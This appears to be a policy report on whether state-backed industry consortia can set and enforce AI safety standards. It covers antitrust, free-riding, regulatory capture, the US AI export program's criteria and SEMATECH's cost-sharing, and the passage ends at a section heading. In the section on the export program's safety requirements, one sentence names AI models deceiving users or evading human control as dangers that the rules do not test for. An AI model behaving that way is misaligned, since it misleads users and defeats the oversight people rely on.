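# Whether state-backed industry consortia can set and enforce AI safety standards

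## What a state-backed consortium is and what it means to set and enforce a standard

A state-backed consortium is a group of competing firms that a government supports with money, legal protection, official recognition or market access. One American example is SEMATECH, which 14 chip makers formed in 1987 and 1988 with government support. Such groups usually exist for economic reasons, but some, or the industries around them, have also written safety rules and checked whether companies followed them. The US government now promotes AI exports through industry consortia and has obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. It is an open question whether such arrangements can set safety standards for AI and make companies follow them.

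A safety standard is a written requirement meant to prevent harm, specific enough that someone can check whether a company meets it. "Before release, have an outside laboratory run these tests and publish the scores" comes much closer to this definition than "Test models carefully," which is too vague to check. Enforcement means checking whether companies meet the standard and penalizing those that do not.

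A state-backed consortium differs from a trade association, a standards body and a regulator. A trade association speaks and lobbies for an industry, and it can exist without government support. A standards body writes technical rules through a procedure that includes outsiders such as customers and public officials. A regulator has the legal power to order a company to stop an activity, and a court will back the order. A consortium can choose its own members, and any authority it has over them comes from their agreement or from the government. Real organizations can fit more than one of these descriptions, so what a group does is a better guide to its type than its name.

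### Four jobs

People often use "setting standards" to cover writing the standard, paying for the work, checking compliance and punishing failure. Different parties can do each job, so an industry group can be excellent at writing standards without punishing violations. In much of the United States, a private association writes the electrical code and sells copies to help pay for it, a city inspector checks the wiring in a new house, and the city refuses an occupancy permit if the wiring fails.

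Checks that a product meets a standard vary a good deal in strength. *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, which contains instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to federal agencies on private standards, calls these checks conformity assessment. The term covers inspection, testing and certification, but also a supplier's own declaration that its product conforms. A claim that companies "have shown compliance" could therefore rest on anything from an outside laboratory's tests to a declaration signed by the company itself.

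### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard when it is first published, but it gains force when someone imposes consequences for ignoring it.

The simplest way to enforce a standard is through a contract. A buyer writes the standard into a purchase order, and a supplier that misses it can lose the sale or face a claim for breach. This requires no official, but it works only to the extent that buyers have bargaining power and check that suppliers comply.

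A law can also cite the standard, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A regulation names a document that a private body wrote, and the penalties for breaking the regulation then apply to breaking the standard. The legal requirement can fall behind the field if the regulation keeps citing an old edition. OMB tells agencies to review the standards they cite every three to five years, or sooner for urgent matters of health and safety, but AI can change a lot in three years.

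Alternatively, a regulator can accept the standard as a means of compliance, which is a way for a company to show that it has met a broader legal requirement. The company can propose another method, but it then has to persuade the regulator that the method is good enough. This can make a legally optional standard nearly compulsory in practice.

Finally, a government can make the standard a condition of public support. A company can legally decline to follow it, but risks losing a grant, a federal contract or a place in an export scheme. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the company wants the support and whether officials are prepared to withdraw it.

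The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and procurement instead of writing their own, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own must report its reasons. An OMB circular, last revised in January 2016 (OMB, 2016), defines a consensus body as one in which interested parties can take part, no single interest dominates, participants get due process and can appeal, and decisions rest on general but not necessarily unanimous agreement.

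A consortium that picks its own members would struggle to meet the first two conditions. Agencies might still adopt its standards, because they may use standards from other bodies where no suitable consensus standard exists. Under the policy, agencies rather than industry keep the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they can reject a consensus standard as impractical if it is inadequate for their purpose.

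### Why competitors who agree on rules need legal cover

Competitors must first meet, which carries a legal risk in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, weighing their effects on competition. A company that wins an antitrust suit can normally collect three times its loss, known as treble damages.

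A safety rule can look like a restraint of trade. If the leading firms agree to buy only from suppliers that pass a test, a supplier that fails can accuse the firms of conspiring to shut it out. If the firms agree to hold back a product until it passes, customers can accuse them of conspiring to restrict supply.

Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. As amended, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the activities it covers. A venture or standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its plans can be liable for only actual damages, rather than treble damages. A court can still find the conduct unlawful.

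The act's protection has gaps that matter for safety. Members of a joint venture may study a problem, run tests and pool research results, but the act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict what members make or sell outside the venture. A pact among AI developers to delay releases until their models pass a test would seem to be excluded. That would not make the pact illegal, but the developers would be subject to ordinary antitrust law.

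Standards bodies have more room under U.S. antitrust law. Congress has protected them when they write a consensus standard or use it in conformity assessment, but not when they set prices, divide markets or exchange commercial information needlessly. The protection does not extend to companies that take part in a body's work and stand to benefit from it, which remain fully liable, including for treble damages.

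To be covered by the 2004 act, a standards body also has to meet its requirements of openness and balance. When the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO, a group that sets standards for testing anti-malware software, AMTSO's side invoked the act. The Justice Department intervened in June 2019 and argued that the court should not dismiss the per se claims yet, because whether AMTSO met those requirements was a question of fact (Competition Policy International, 2019). An AI consortium made up only of the largest developers could face the same question.

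### Free-riding

Even where firms can legally cooperate, each has a reason to free-ride, which means benefiting from a shared effort without paying a share of its cost. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five firms $4 million. The total savings of $20 million exceed the cost, but no firm would pay for the test alone. If all five split the cost, each comes out $2 million ahead. If one declines and the other four split it, those four each come out $1.5 million ahead, while the fifth comes out $4 million ahead.

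Whether firms will pay for a consortium's work depends largely on whether it can withhold the benefit from those that don't. If a safety test is software that runs only for members, a firm has to pay or go without it. But if the benefit is greater public trust in the industry, or avoiding an accident that would provoke a harsh new law, firms that don't pay get it too. Much of the value of safety work comes from preventing accidents, and a consortium can't easily limit that benefit to paying members.

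Economists have modeled a similar problem in research, where one firm's work often helps its rivals. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reviews models in which the spillover, the share of the benefit that reaches other firms, is a coefficient β. It ranges from 0, where a rival gains nothing from a firm's research, to 1, where the rival gains as much as the firm itself. The models predict the least effective research, of all the arrangements compared, when firms share all their results through a joint venture but each decides how much to contribute. They predict the most effective research when the firms also commit jointly to fixed contributions.

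Commitment does not always increase research, however. When firms do their research separately and agree only on how much to spend, the agreement raises research if spillovers (β) are high and lowers it if they are low. With low spillovers, a firm's research mostly wins business from its rivals, so an agreement lets them all do less. These models concern research that cuts production costs, and safety may behave differently, but companies that had been competing to look safest could plausibly reach a similar agreement.

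### Capture

Firms that have learned to act together can also jointly influence the people who oversee them. Capture means that a regulator or standards body comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

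George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) starts from the state's power to compel, which no company has. An industry can try to use that power to get cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt substitutes for its product, or price controls that stop its members undercutting one another. Barriers are often worth more to an industry than subsidies, because subsidies attract new competitors who take a share. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the US airline business, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

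An industry can win political favors at the expense of voters who vastly outnumber it. Each voter loses too little from any one favor to make learning about it worthwhile, while the companies gain enough to reward helpful politicians with votes and money. ProMarket (2021) traces this argument to Mancur Olson, a theorist of collective action, from whom Stigler took the idea that a compact group of producers organizes more successfully than scattered consumers. For consortia, this means that the industries best able to overcome free-riding and write a common standard are also the most able to distort it in their own favor.

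In the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, apparently to protect the roads. Stigler found that the weight limits tended to be tighter where the average railroad haul was short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so the public's interest in its highways played some part too.

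This practice of inferring a rule's purpose from who benefited has drawn heavy criticism, since almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that showing capture requires an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, but under strong capture it does not.

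Capture can make a standard too strict as well as too lax. Stigler mainly had in mind rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. A rule can also do some good while still favoring incumbents. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, whose high costs large established companies can bear far more easily than small innovators. An AI safety standard that only the biggest developers could afford to meet would have the same problem.

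A regulator that only lacks staff or expertise can produce results similar to those of a captured one. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models an agency that can learn about a complex field only by monitoring a firm's efforts to regulate itself. As the field grows more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers, even without bribes or threats. One-sided information can have a similar effect on well-meaning officials. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) cites a study of 39 rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before each rule was proposed, business interests had an average of 84 informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups.

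The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw US offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agency has been captured. Shapiro considers it a clear case, citing the oil industry's influence over its policy and its dual duty to promote drilling and keep it safe. *Reform in Real Time* describes a long shift in political and public opinion toward producing oil and gas and away from ensuring safe drilling. That suggests the agency was following opinion, which is a different failing from capture.

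The best evidence for telling capture from incapacity is a record of what officials knew. A shortage of inspectors might explain why nobody looked for a fault, but it doesn't explain why superiors dropped the matter after inspectors found one and the company complained. An understaffed agency should also do better once it gets engineers and money, whereas a captured one may go on as before. A tilt toward industry is weak evidence of capture by itself, since the 2017 model predicts one without any capture. Sometimes the industry causes the shortage. Shapiro counts budget cuts as a route to capture because companies gain from weaker enforcement, though Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence that the companies had worked for the cuts.

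### The cases

Nine arrangements in AI, chip making and aviation divide the four jobs in different ways. The American AI Exports Program, which the government renamed the American SI Exports Program in 2026, promotes packages from industry consortia that make certain promises in return. SEMATECH had to get rival chip makers to share the cost of common research. Chip makers, as customers rather than regulators, got their equipment suppliers to meet safety guidelines. The same industry cut its greenhouse gas emissions under a pledge that nobody could enforce. In aviation, industry wrote rules for aircraft software that became a route to legal approval. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators have pooled their safety data to look for hazards. Boeing's own staff checked its aircraft on the regulator's behalf, a practice called delegation. Countries that import aircraft check the exporting country's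 approval in their own ways. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, AI companies made safety commitments that remain voluntary.

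## What US AI export consortia must promise to win government backing

Through the American AI Exports Program, the US government helps groups of companies sell AI abroad. Under rules the Commerce Department published in April 2026, a group must show that it can supply a complete AI system, that its main suppliers meet nationality and ownership requirements, and that the system has cybersecurity protections. It does not have to test its models for dangerous capabilities, report incidents or hire an outside auditor.

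An export consortium is closer to a supply chain than to a consortium like SEMATECH, whose members were rivals in the same business. One member may provide chips, another the AI model and a third the software that customers use, so most of the competition is between consortia. A safety rule that one consortium adopted would not bind the others.

### From executive order to call for proposals

Executive Order 14320, which President Trump issued on July 23, 2025, directed Commerce to set up the program and invite proposals from industry-led consortia. Commerce's summary of the order in the Federal Register lists five conditions, none of which concerns how an AI model behaves. Each proposal had to offer a "full-stack" package, from chips to applications, and name target countries or regions. It also had to explain who would build, own and run the data centers, list the federal help the group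 wanted, and comply with US rules on exports, outbound investment and end users.

The order's wider aim, as quoted by CyberScoop, is to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide," which could include safety standards. But the program can spread American safety standards only if it requires the export packages to meet them.

The U.S. Department of Commerce had a chance to add such standards when it sought public comment in October 2025. Its request for information in the Federal Register contained 28 questions. One was about what conditions, beyond those already in law, consortia should meet to get federal support. Others were about how consortia should govern themselves and whether the program should promote "high-quality technical standards" abroad. Commenters could have proposed mandatory model testing in answer to any of these, though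 Commerce did not raise the subject. Commerce later extended the deadline from November 28 to December 13, and the request drew 238 comments.

In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* reported delays and some confusion in the program's rollout. Applications did not open until April 1, and they closed on June 30.

### The five layers and who may supply them

The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes US exports, sets out the detailed terms in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team with a package that US officials can offer to many foreign buyers. It doesn't need a customer when it applies, but it must name at least one target country or regional bloc and identify the foreign competition there.

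The package must cover five layers, and in each one the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. The tests of origin and ownership vary by layer and refer to "countries of concern," a legal category that includes China.

| Layer | What it includes | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | Commerce presumes that the hardware has enough US content at 51 percent of its value |
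| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | No member supplying this layer has its base or majority owner in a country of concern |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | Americans own and control at least 51 percent of the model's owner, and no one from a country of concern owns or controls it |
| 4. Security | Security and cybersecurity for models and systems | Same as for data |
| 5. Applications | Uses such as health care, finance or defense | Same as for data |

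Salesforce, a business software company, put together one of the packages that Commerce eventually accepted. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's cloud architecture, with its subsidiary Informatica handling data governance. The AI agents use models from Salesforce and other companies, and customers reach the agents through Salesforce's platform. One company and its subsidiaries can therefore supply much of a consortium. The rules set no minimum number of members and require no particular legal structure.

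Every consortium needs an "anchor member" to submit the proposal and act as its single point of contact with the government. The anchor must be a US company with its principal place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. It must also affirm that it has experience selling abroad and can manage delivery in several countries. The notice does not require the anchor to check whether other members operate safely.

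The 51 percent figure for hardware is a presumption, so a proposal can succeed without reaching it or fail despite reaching it. In a package with $200 million of hardware, at least $102 million of that value should come from US manufacturing, including American inputs, assembly and related services. If Commerce learns that the hardware falls short, it "may contact the proposer to request adjustments."

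The ownership test for models has an exception for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For example, an American company could include an open-weight model from a French developer if it handled the model's deployment, fine-tuning, security and support, but it could not include one from a Chinese developer. These rules control who profits from a model and who can influence it. They do not measure what the model can do, so an American model passes the ownership test whether or not it could help someone build a weapon.

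The notice is less clear about hardware from countries of concern. It bars companies from those countries as members, subcontractors or local partners, but requires applicants to disclose any hardware or infrastructure that such companies provide. That seems to allow some components from suppliers outside those roles, as long as the applicant reports them.

Commerce can also make an exception for a foreign company that it calls a "National Champion Enterprise." Such a company may be the largest hardware supplier in a package or provide its AI models, but only in a package for its home country. The Secretary of Commerce must first consult other agencies and find that including the company serves the US national interest. A government that wants its own language model in a national AI system might accept an American package on those terms. The label can be confusing because journalists have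 also used it for American companies. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that applied it to those three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and others.

### How Commerce decides

Proposals went first to an office that Commerce now describes as the main national gateway for exporting American AI (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence," the administration's current term for AI. Staff checked whether each application was complete, and Commerce intended this check to take no more than 14 business days.

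To complete its application, a consortium must identify its members and their owners, describe the package and its target markets, and explain who will build and run the package. It must also list the federal support it wants, argue that the package serves the national interest, flag any export-control issues, and describe its export-control compliance program. It may also include letters from interested buyers and plans for training workers or supplying energy.

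Commerce then reviews the substance with the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The International Trade Administration lists four considerations for the decision:

- whether the proposal complies with the program's requirements
- whether it could advance the goals of the executive order
- its national security posture, including who will use the technology and for what
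- its cybersecurity design and alignment with American standards

Commerce uses no scoring formula and can weigh these considerations differently for each proposal, which lets it fit its decisions to very different markets. It also set no limit on the number of packages. Any proposal that officials find to be in the national interest gets designation, and applicants who fail can revise their proposals and try again. A company that offers stricter safety testing than its rivals therefore does not take a place from them.

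### What designation brings

When a package is designated, US officials add it to a menu they present to foreign governments and companies. They also give the consortium at least one of four benefits, depending on what they judge to be in the US interest. They may introduce the consortium to foreign counterparts and advocate for it in particular deals, present it at program events, prioritize its export-license applications for review, or refer it to federal agencies that offer financing.

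The financing could be valuable, but it isn't guaranteed. Under Executive Order 14320, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies chaired by the Secretary of State, coordinates loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and other tools. But each agency keeps its own legal authority and underwriting standards. The program's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, advertises "priority access to federal financing," while the notice offers only "priority routing" for available financing referrals, which don't oblige anyone to lend.

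Commerce also says that designation does not guarantee a consortium an export license, federal money, or any specific form of government advocacy. A foreign buyer can choose another supplier, and Commerce can support a rival consortium, or a company outside the program, for the same opportunity.

The notice also says that antitrust law still applies in full to members of a designated consortium, so it would cover any agreement among them to hold back untested models.

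### What the rules require on safety

The rules come closest to addressing safety in their security requirements. Every package must include a security layer, and the anchor member must describe the privacy and security measures that will protect the software and AI systems. The application must also identify the American cybersecurity standards those measures would meet, or comparable frameworks suited to the target market.

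The International Trade Administration names two examples, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that develops technical standards and guidance. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes an organization should aim for in managing cyber risk, such as detecting intrusions and recovering from them. Special Publication 800-53B groups security controls for federal computer systems into baselines, with more controls for systems where a breach would do more harm. Commerce does not specify which baseline an exporter should meet.

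Cybersecurity matters for AI safety because a thief who copies a powerful model can remove its safeguards. But it mostly keeps intruders out and does little to limit what the system does for authorized users. If a package contained a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, its encryption, staff access controls and intrusion monitoring could all meet a NIST baseline without changing the answers a paying customer gets. NIST published a separate framework for managing AI risks in 2023, but Commerce did not cite it in the notice.

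The notice does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, or for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving users or evading human control. It sets no level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to export. If a model causes serious harm after a sale, the notice does not require the consortium to tell Commerce or other buyers. Government officials review the application, but no outside auditor has to examine the model, the developer or the finished system.

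Officials do have some room to consider these dangers. Their assessment of national security covers "other risk-mitigation considerations," which could include a model's ability to help hackers. They can also request clarifying information before accepting an application as complete. An official worried about a model could therefore ask its developer for test results, and Commerce could refuse designation if the response was unsatisfactory.

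That discretion falls short of a safety standard because the notice doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or what result would be good enough, and outsiders can't tell whether officials considered the matter at all. The cybersecurity provisions are more concrete, but an applicant can meet them by describing its own plans and choosing a comparable framework. The ownership rules are much easier to check because an official can compare the application with corporate records.

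On the program's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce calls the menu a list of "vetted" packages. A foreign health ministry could reasonably take that to mean that someone had tested the AI for safety, but the published criteria mainly cover national interest, ownership, export controls and cybersecurity. AI companies made separate promises about safety controls in the Accord five months after Commerce published these criteria.

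### Whether Commerce can remove a package

A company has more reason to keep its promises if breaking them could get its package removed from the menu. The International Trade Administration's notice includes no procedure for removing a package. It also sets no expiry date for designations, no requirement for regular reports and no list of violations that would lead to suspension. Its closing provisions let Commerce modify, suspend or terminate "this call for proposals," but that power covers the application process, not packages already on the menu.

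Commerce could still penalize a consortium for bad conduct. It does not have to give a designated package any particular benefit, so officials could stop recommending the package to foreign governments or give its license applications no priority. Commerce could also attach terms to the written notices it sends successful applicants. Because designation depends on a judgment about the national interest, the department could plausibly justify withdrawing it if that judgment changed.

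This kind of pressure is hard to rely on because nobody knows in advance what will trigger it. A developer deciding whether to delay a sale for more safety tests would have to guess whether officials would care. Officials would also have to act against a package they had been promoting, with no published rule to cite when the company objected.

### Conditions that come from export law

Designated consortia must still comply with export controls, which impose firmer conditions than the program does. They can lose a sale if Commerce denies a license. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, has recently set some quite specific requirements.

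The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on November 19, restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this license requirement if they meet reporting conditions. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

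On November 23, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal that imposes conditions on a single buyer country, Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for US-operated data centers there. The deal sets security requirements for physical and remote access and requires checks on customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. Commerce did not present the deal as part of the export program.

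These requirements are meant to keep chips and computing power away from adversaries, and they don't establish that a model is safe for its intended customers. But export controls can also apply to individual models. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted limits on two Anthropic models in June 2026 after reviewing national security concerns. The government can therefore hold back a particular model while it investigates, though in this case it used a power separate from designation.

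The Commerce Department wrote customer checks, reporting duties and continuing oversight into its chip controls, so a lack of legal or technical skill is unlikely to explain the contrast with the export program. Commerce could require similar measures of designated consortia, though testing models would take different expertise from tracking chips.

### The first 33 consortia and the route for single deals

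Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department had intended to decide on each application within 60 days of finding it complete, which would have meant about late September for one that arrived complete on the last day. It announced the first designations on November 16.

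Commerce chose 33 consortia, or about 42 percent of applicants. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 anchor companies on the published list, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Several lead more than one consortium. If Commerce wanted to add a safety requirement, it could start by negotiating with these 19 companies, which are already its official contacts. The designations gave the consortia access to government support but no export contracts.

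IANS and Stan both describe the package layers and the government's help in their accounts of the announcement, but neither reports a new requirement for model testing, incident reporting or outside audits. The selected companies may still have such safeguards, and some may test their models extensively for their own reasons or because a customer insists on it, but the published criteria did not require them to.

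Commerce also announced a second route, scheduled to open on November 30, for "on-demand" consortia. Companies form one in response to a particular foreign opportunity and need to supply only the layers the deal calls for. A country that already has data centers could buy an American model and an application without American chips.

This route makes the program more useful to smaller or specialized companies, which might struggle to assemble all five layers. It could also weaken the requirement for a security layer, the one safety-related element that every pre-set package must include. If a buyer wanted only a model and an application, the consortium might not have to offer a security layer unless Commerce required one as a condition of the deal.

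## How SEMATECH shared costs and limited free-riding

SEMATECH's members were direct competitors, unlike most partners in an AI export consortium, and they had to pay jointly for research that could also help companies that paid nothing. They did so for more than a decade, at first with government money and then without it. But SEMATECH worked on manufacturing technology, and one of its main defenses against free-riding would be hard to use for safety.

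### Why the chip makers and the government joined forces

Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of chips in 1985. In the National Academies' *The SEMATECH Contribution*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalls that his colleague Andy Grove called the market-share charts "X curves" because the American line was falling as the Japanese line rose. Japanese factories also wasted fewer chips. A manufacturer makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and the yield is the percentage that work. In 1986 the average yield was 60 percent in the United States and 75 percent in Japan, according to industry figures in *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

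Observers in both countries gave much of the credit to Japan's VLSI project of the late 1970s, a government-industry partnership to develop very large-scale integrated circuits (chips with a great many components). Flamm and Wang write that the project partly inspired SEMATECH's cooperative design, but they also point to a later revisionist assessment of the VLSI project. American policymakers may have copied a model that had achieved less than they thought.

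SEMATECH won federal funding on defense grounds. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, warned that the decline of American chip makers could threaten national security, since advanced weapons depended on chips. Opponents objected to the government directly promoting an industry, but that December Congress authorized the Defense Department to pay half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. By the end of 1991 the member companies had contributed $393 million and the department $370 million.

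SEMATECH's 14 founders, which included IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard, made up 80 percent of the US chip manufacturing industry, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* (Poster, Postek and colleagues, 2022). Free-riding is easier to manage in such a concentrated industry because a few large firms receive most of the benefit and can see which firms have not joined.

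### Who ran it and who reviewed it

SEMATECH was a nonprofit corporation whose charter barred it from making chips for sale. Its board set general policy and chose the chief executive. Each member had one vote regardless of how much it paid, and a sister organization of 138 equipment and materials suppliers had a single vote. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a non-voting seat, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

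Congress deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change the research program. The money came as grants rather than research contracts, so SEMATECH could drop a project without renegotiating a list of promised results. But DARPA had some leverage. Before providing funding in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise a more detailed work plan and to set aside at least a fifth of its budget for outside research, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

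Congress also expected an advisory council of officials and industry members to provide direction, but as of November 1989 the council had never met because nobody had appointed its industry members (GAO's *SEMATECH's Start-up Activities*). The financial reviews worked better. GAO examined the audit of SEMATECH's accounts every year, and GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) judged the outside auditor's opinion on the 1990 accounts reliable. The report also noted that SEMATECH had still not followed GAO's suggestion to disclose payments to its chief operating officer after that person left.

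These reviews covered spending and technical progress. For its July 1992 report, GAO relied mainly on written answers from SEMATECH, its members and DARPA. Written answers may be enough to learn whether members like a research program, but they would be a weak way to check whether members obey a safety rule.

Member companies also lent SEMATECH about 220 engineers at a time, or about 60 percent of its technical staff, typically for 6 to 30 months. Some arrived with pet projects from their own companies that had little to do with the common research plan, and SEMATECH set up an investment council to keep managers from fighting over contracts. But the loans also helped member companies learn what SEMATECH had learned. Executives told GAO that technology was easiest to transfer from person to person, and companies outside the consortium had no engineers at SEMATECH who could bring it back.

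### What each member paid

Under SEMATECH's original rule, each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor revenue each year. The minimum was $1 million, and the maximum was 15 percent of the private share of the budget. With a private share of $100 million, no company paid more than $15 million.

For a company with $50 million in chip revenue, the minimum would raise the bill from $500,000, or 1 percent of revenue, to $1 million, or 2 percent. For a company with $2 billion, the cap would lower the bill from $20 million to $15 million, or 0.75 percent. The smaller company would pay more than two and a half times the larger one's rate. Any company with less than $100 million in chip revenue paid more than 1 percent, and any company with more than $1.5 billion paid less.

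The minimum dues kept members from joining for a token sum and relying on the others' contributions. They also kept small companies out. When GAO interviewed executives at 10 chip makers outside the consortium, most said their companies were too small to afford the dues. SEMATECH defended the rule by pointing out that small members had an equal vote and equal access to the technology. Those benefits did little for companies that could not afford to join, and an AI consortium with similar dues would leave its standards to the largest developers.

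SEMATECH also tried to stop companies from waiting to see whether it succeeded before joining. A late joiner had to pay back dues for every year since the founding, so a company on the minimum rate would have owed about $5 million for the first five years. By mid-1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop this requirement, but it had no serious applicants.

### When staying out pays

A simple example shows the problem the dues and the subsidy had to overcome. Suppose a research project costs 100 and is worth 20 to each of ten firms. No firm would pay for it alone, but if all ten split the cost equally, each pays 10 and comes out 10 ahead.

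Now suppose that one firm stays out and the other nine go ahead anyway. They pay about 11 each and still come out almost 9 ahead, so the loss of one member does not kill the project. The outsider still receives a share β of the benefit, the spillover, so its gain is 20β. Staying out beats joining when

20β > 10, or β > 1/2.

If the government pays half the cost, each of ten members pays only 5 and comes out 15 ahead. Staying out then pays only when

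20β > 15, or β > 3/4.

The subsidy therefore keeps the group together over a wider range of spillovers. It also lowers the minimum number of firms needed for each member to come out ahead from six to three. That protects the project if members leave, but it also makes leaving more tempting, because a firm can be more confident that the others will continue without it.

No partial subsidy is enough if the whole benefit spills over, because an outsider gets the full 20 for free while a member gets 20 minus whatever it pays. The remaining options are to compel firms to pay, have the government pay for everything, or reduce β.

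### How SEMATECH held back results

SEMATECH tried to reduce β. At first, its rules barred equipment makers for one year from selling nonmembers anything they had developed with its help. It also licensed its own know-how only to members for two years. Chip makers introduced a new generation of memory chips about every three years, so a one-year wait could put an outsider a third of a generation behind.

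*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that nonmembers and equipment makers attacked the one-year ban, and that SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members kept only the right to order new equipment first, which put them six to nine months ahead of nonmembers. SEMATECH also dropped the two-year rule on know-how.

The ban had worked against SEMATECH's goal of strong American equipment makers, because those companies needed customers around the world, including Japanese chip makers. But one member, Rockwell, told GAO that such sales reduced the advantage American chip makers could hope to get from the new equipment. The head of a firm that followed the industry warned GAO that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem unless it gave its members a specific competitive benefit.

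Outsiders' gains are hard to gauge. The 10 nonmembers that GAO interviewed generally reported little or no benefit, but the new equipment was only beginning to reach the market in 1992. Members still had some advantages that did not depend on a sales ban. Their engineers worked inside the consortium, and they could take part in what CSIS calls blind benchmarking, in which companies shared about 50 measures of factory performance without revealing which company each figure came from. One member learned that it paid more for electricity than any of the others and used the data to get a lower price.

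### Why withholding results fails for safety

Withholding results from outsiders works when they alone bear the loss. A chip maker that has to wait a year for better equipment makes worse chips in the meantime, which does not harm its competitors. But if an AI developer has to wait a year for a better safety test, it may cause an accident, and the public and lawmakers may not distinguish it from the rest of the industry.

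Suppose the project in the example is a safety test that ten AI developers could use. It still costs 100 and is worth 20 to each developer, but only 2 of the 20 comes from improving the developer's own product. The other 18 comes from a lower chance of an accident anywhere in the industry that would scare off customers or lead to a harsh law. Suppose also that each developer accounts for a tenth of the risk of such an accident.

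If one developer stays out and the members refuse to give it the test, the shared benefit falls by a tenth, from 18 to 16.2. The outsider gets 16.2 without paying, but would get only 10 by joining, so withholding the test does not persuade it to join. A 50 percent subsidy would raise the gain from joining to 15, which is still less than 16.2. Each of the nine members also loses 1.8 because a competitor goes untested. They would be better off giving the test away, but then no developer would have a reason to pay for it.

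These numbers are invented, and different numbers would give a different answer. If customers refused to buy from developers that had not passed the test, most of the test's value would be private, and withholding it would work again. Chip makers later used their power as customers this way by requiring equipment suppliers to meet safety guidelines.

SEMATECH got companies to adopt some common standards without punishing anyone. It wrote a standard method for calculating the full cost of owning a machine, including operating costs and spoiled wafers. At least 8 of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions adopted it, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software. One member said SEMATECH could impose standardization on equipment and software suppliers, which no chip maker could achieve alone. But these standards saved companies money, so a safety standard that costs them money by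 delaying a product would need stronger enforcement.

### A change of direction, three departures and GCA

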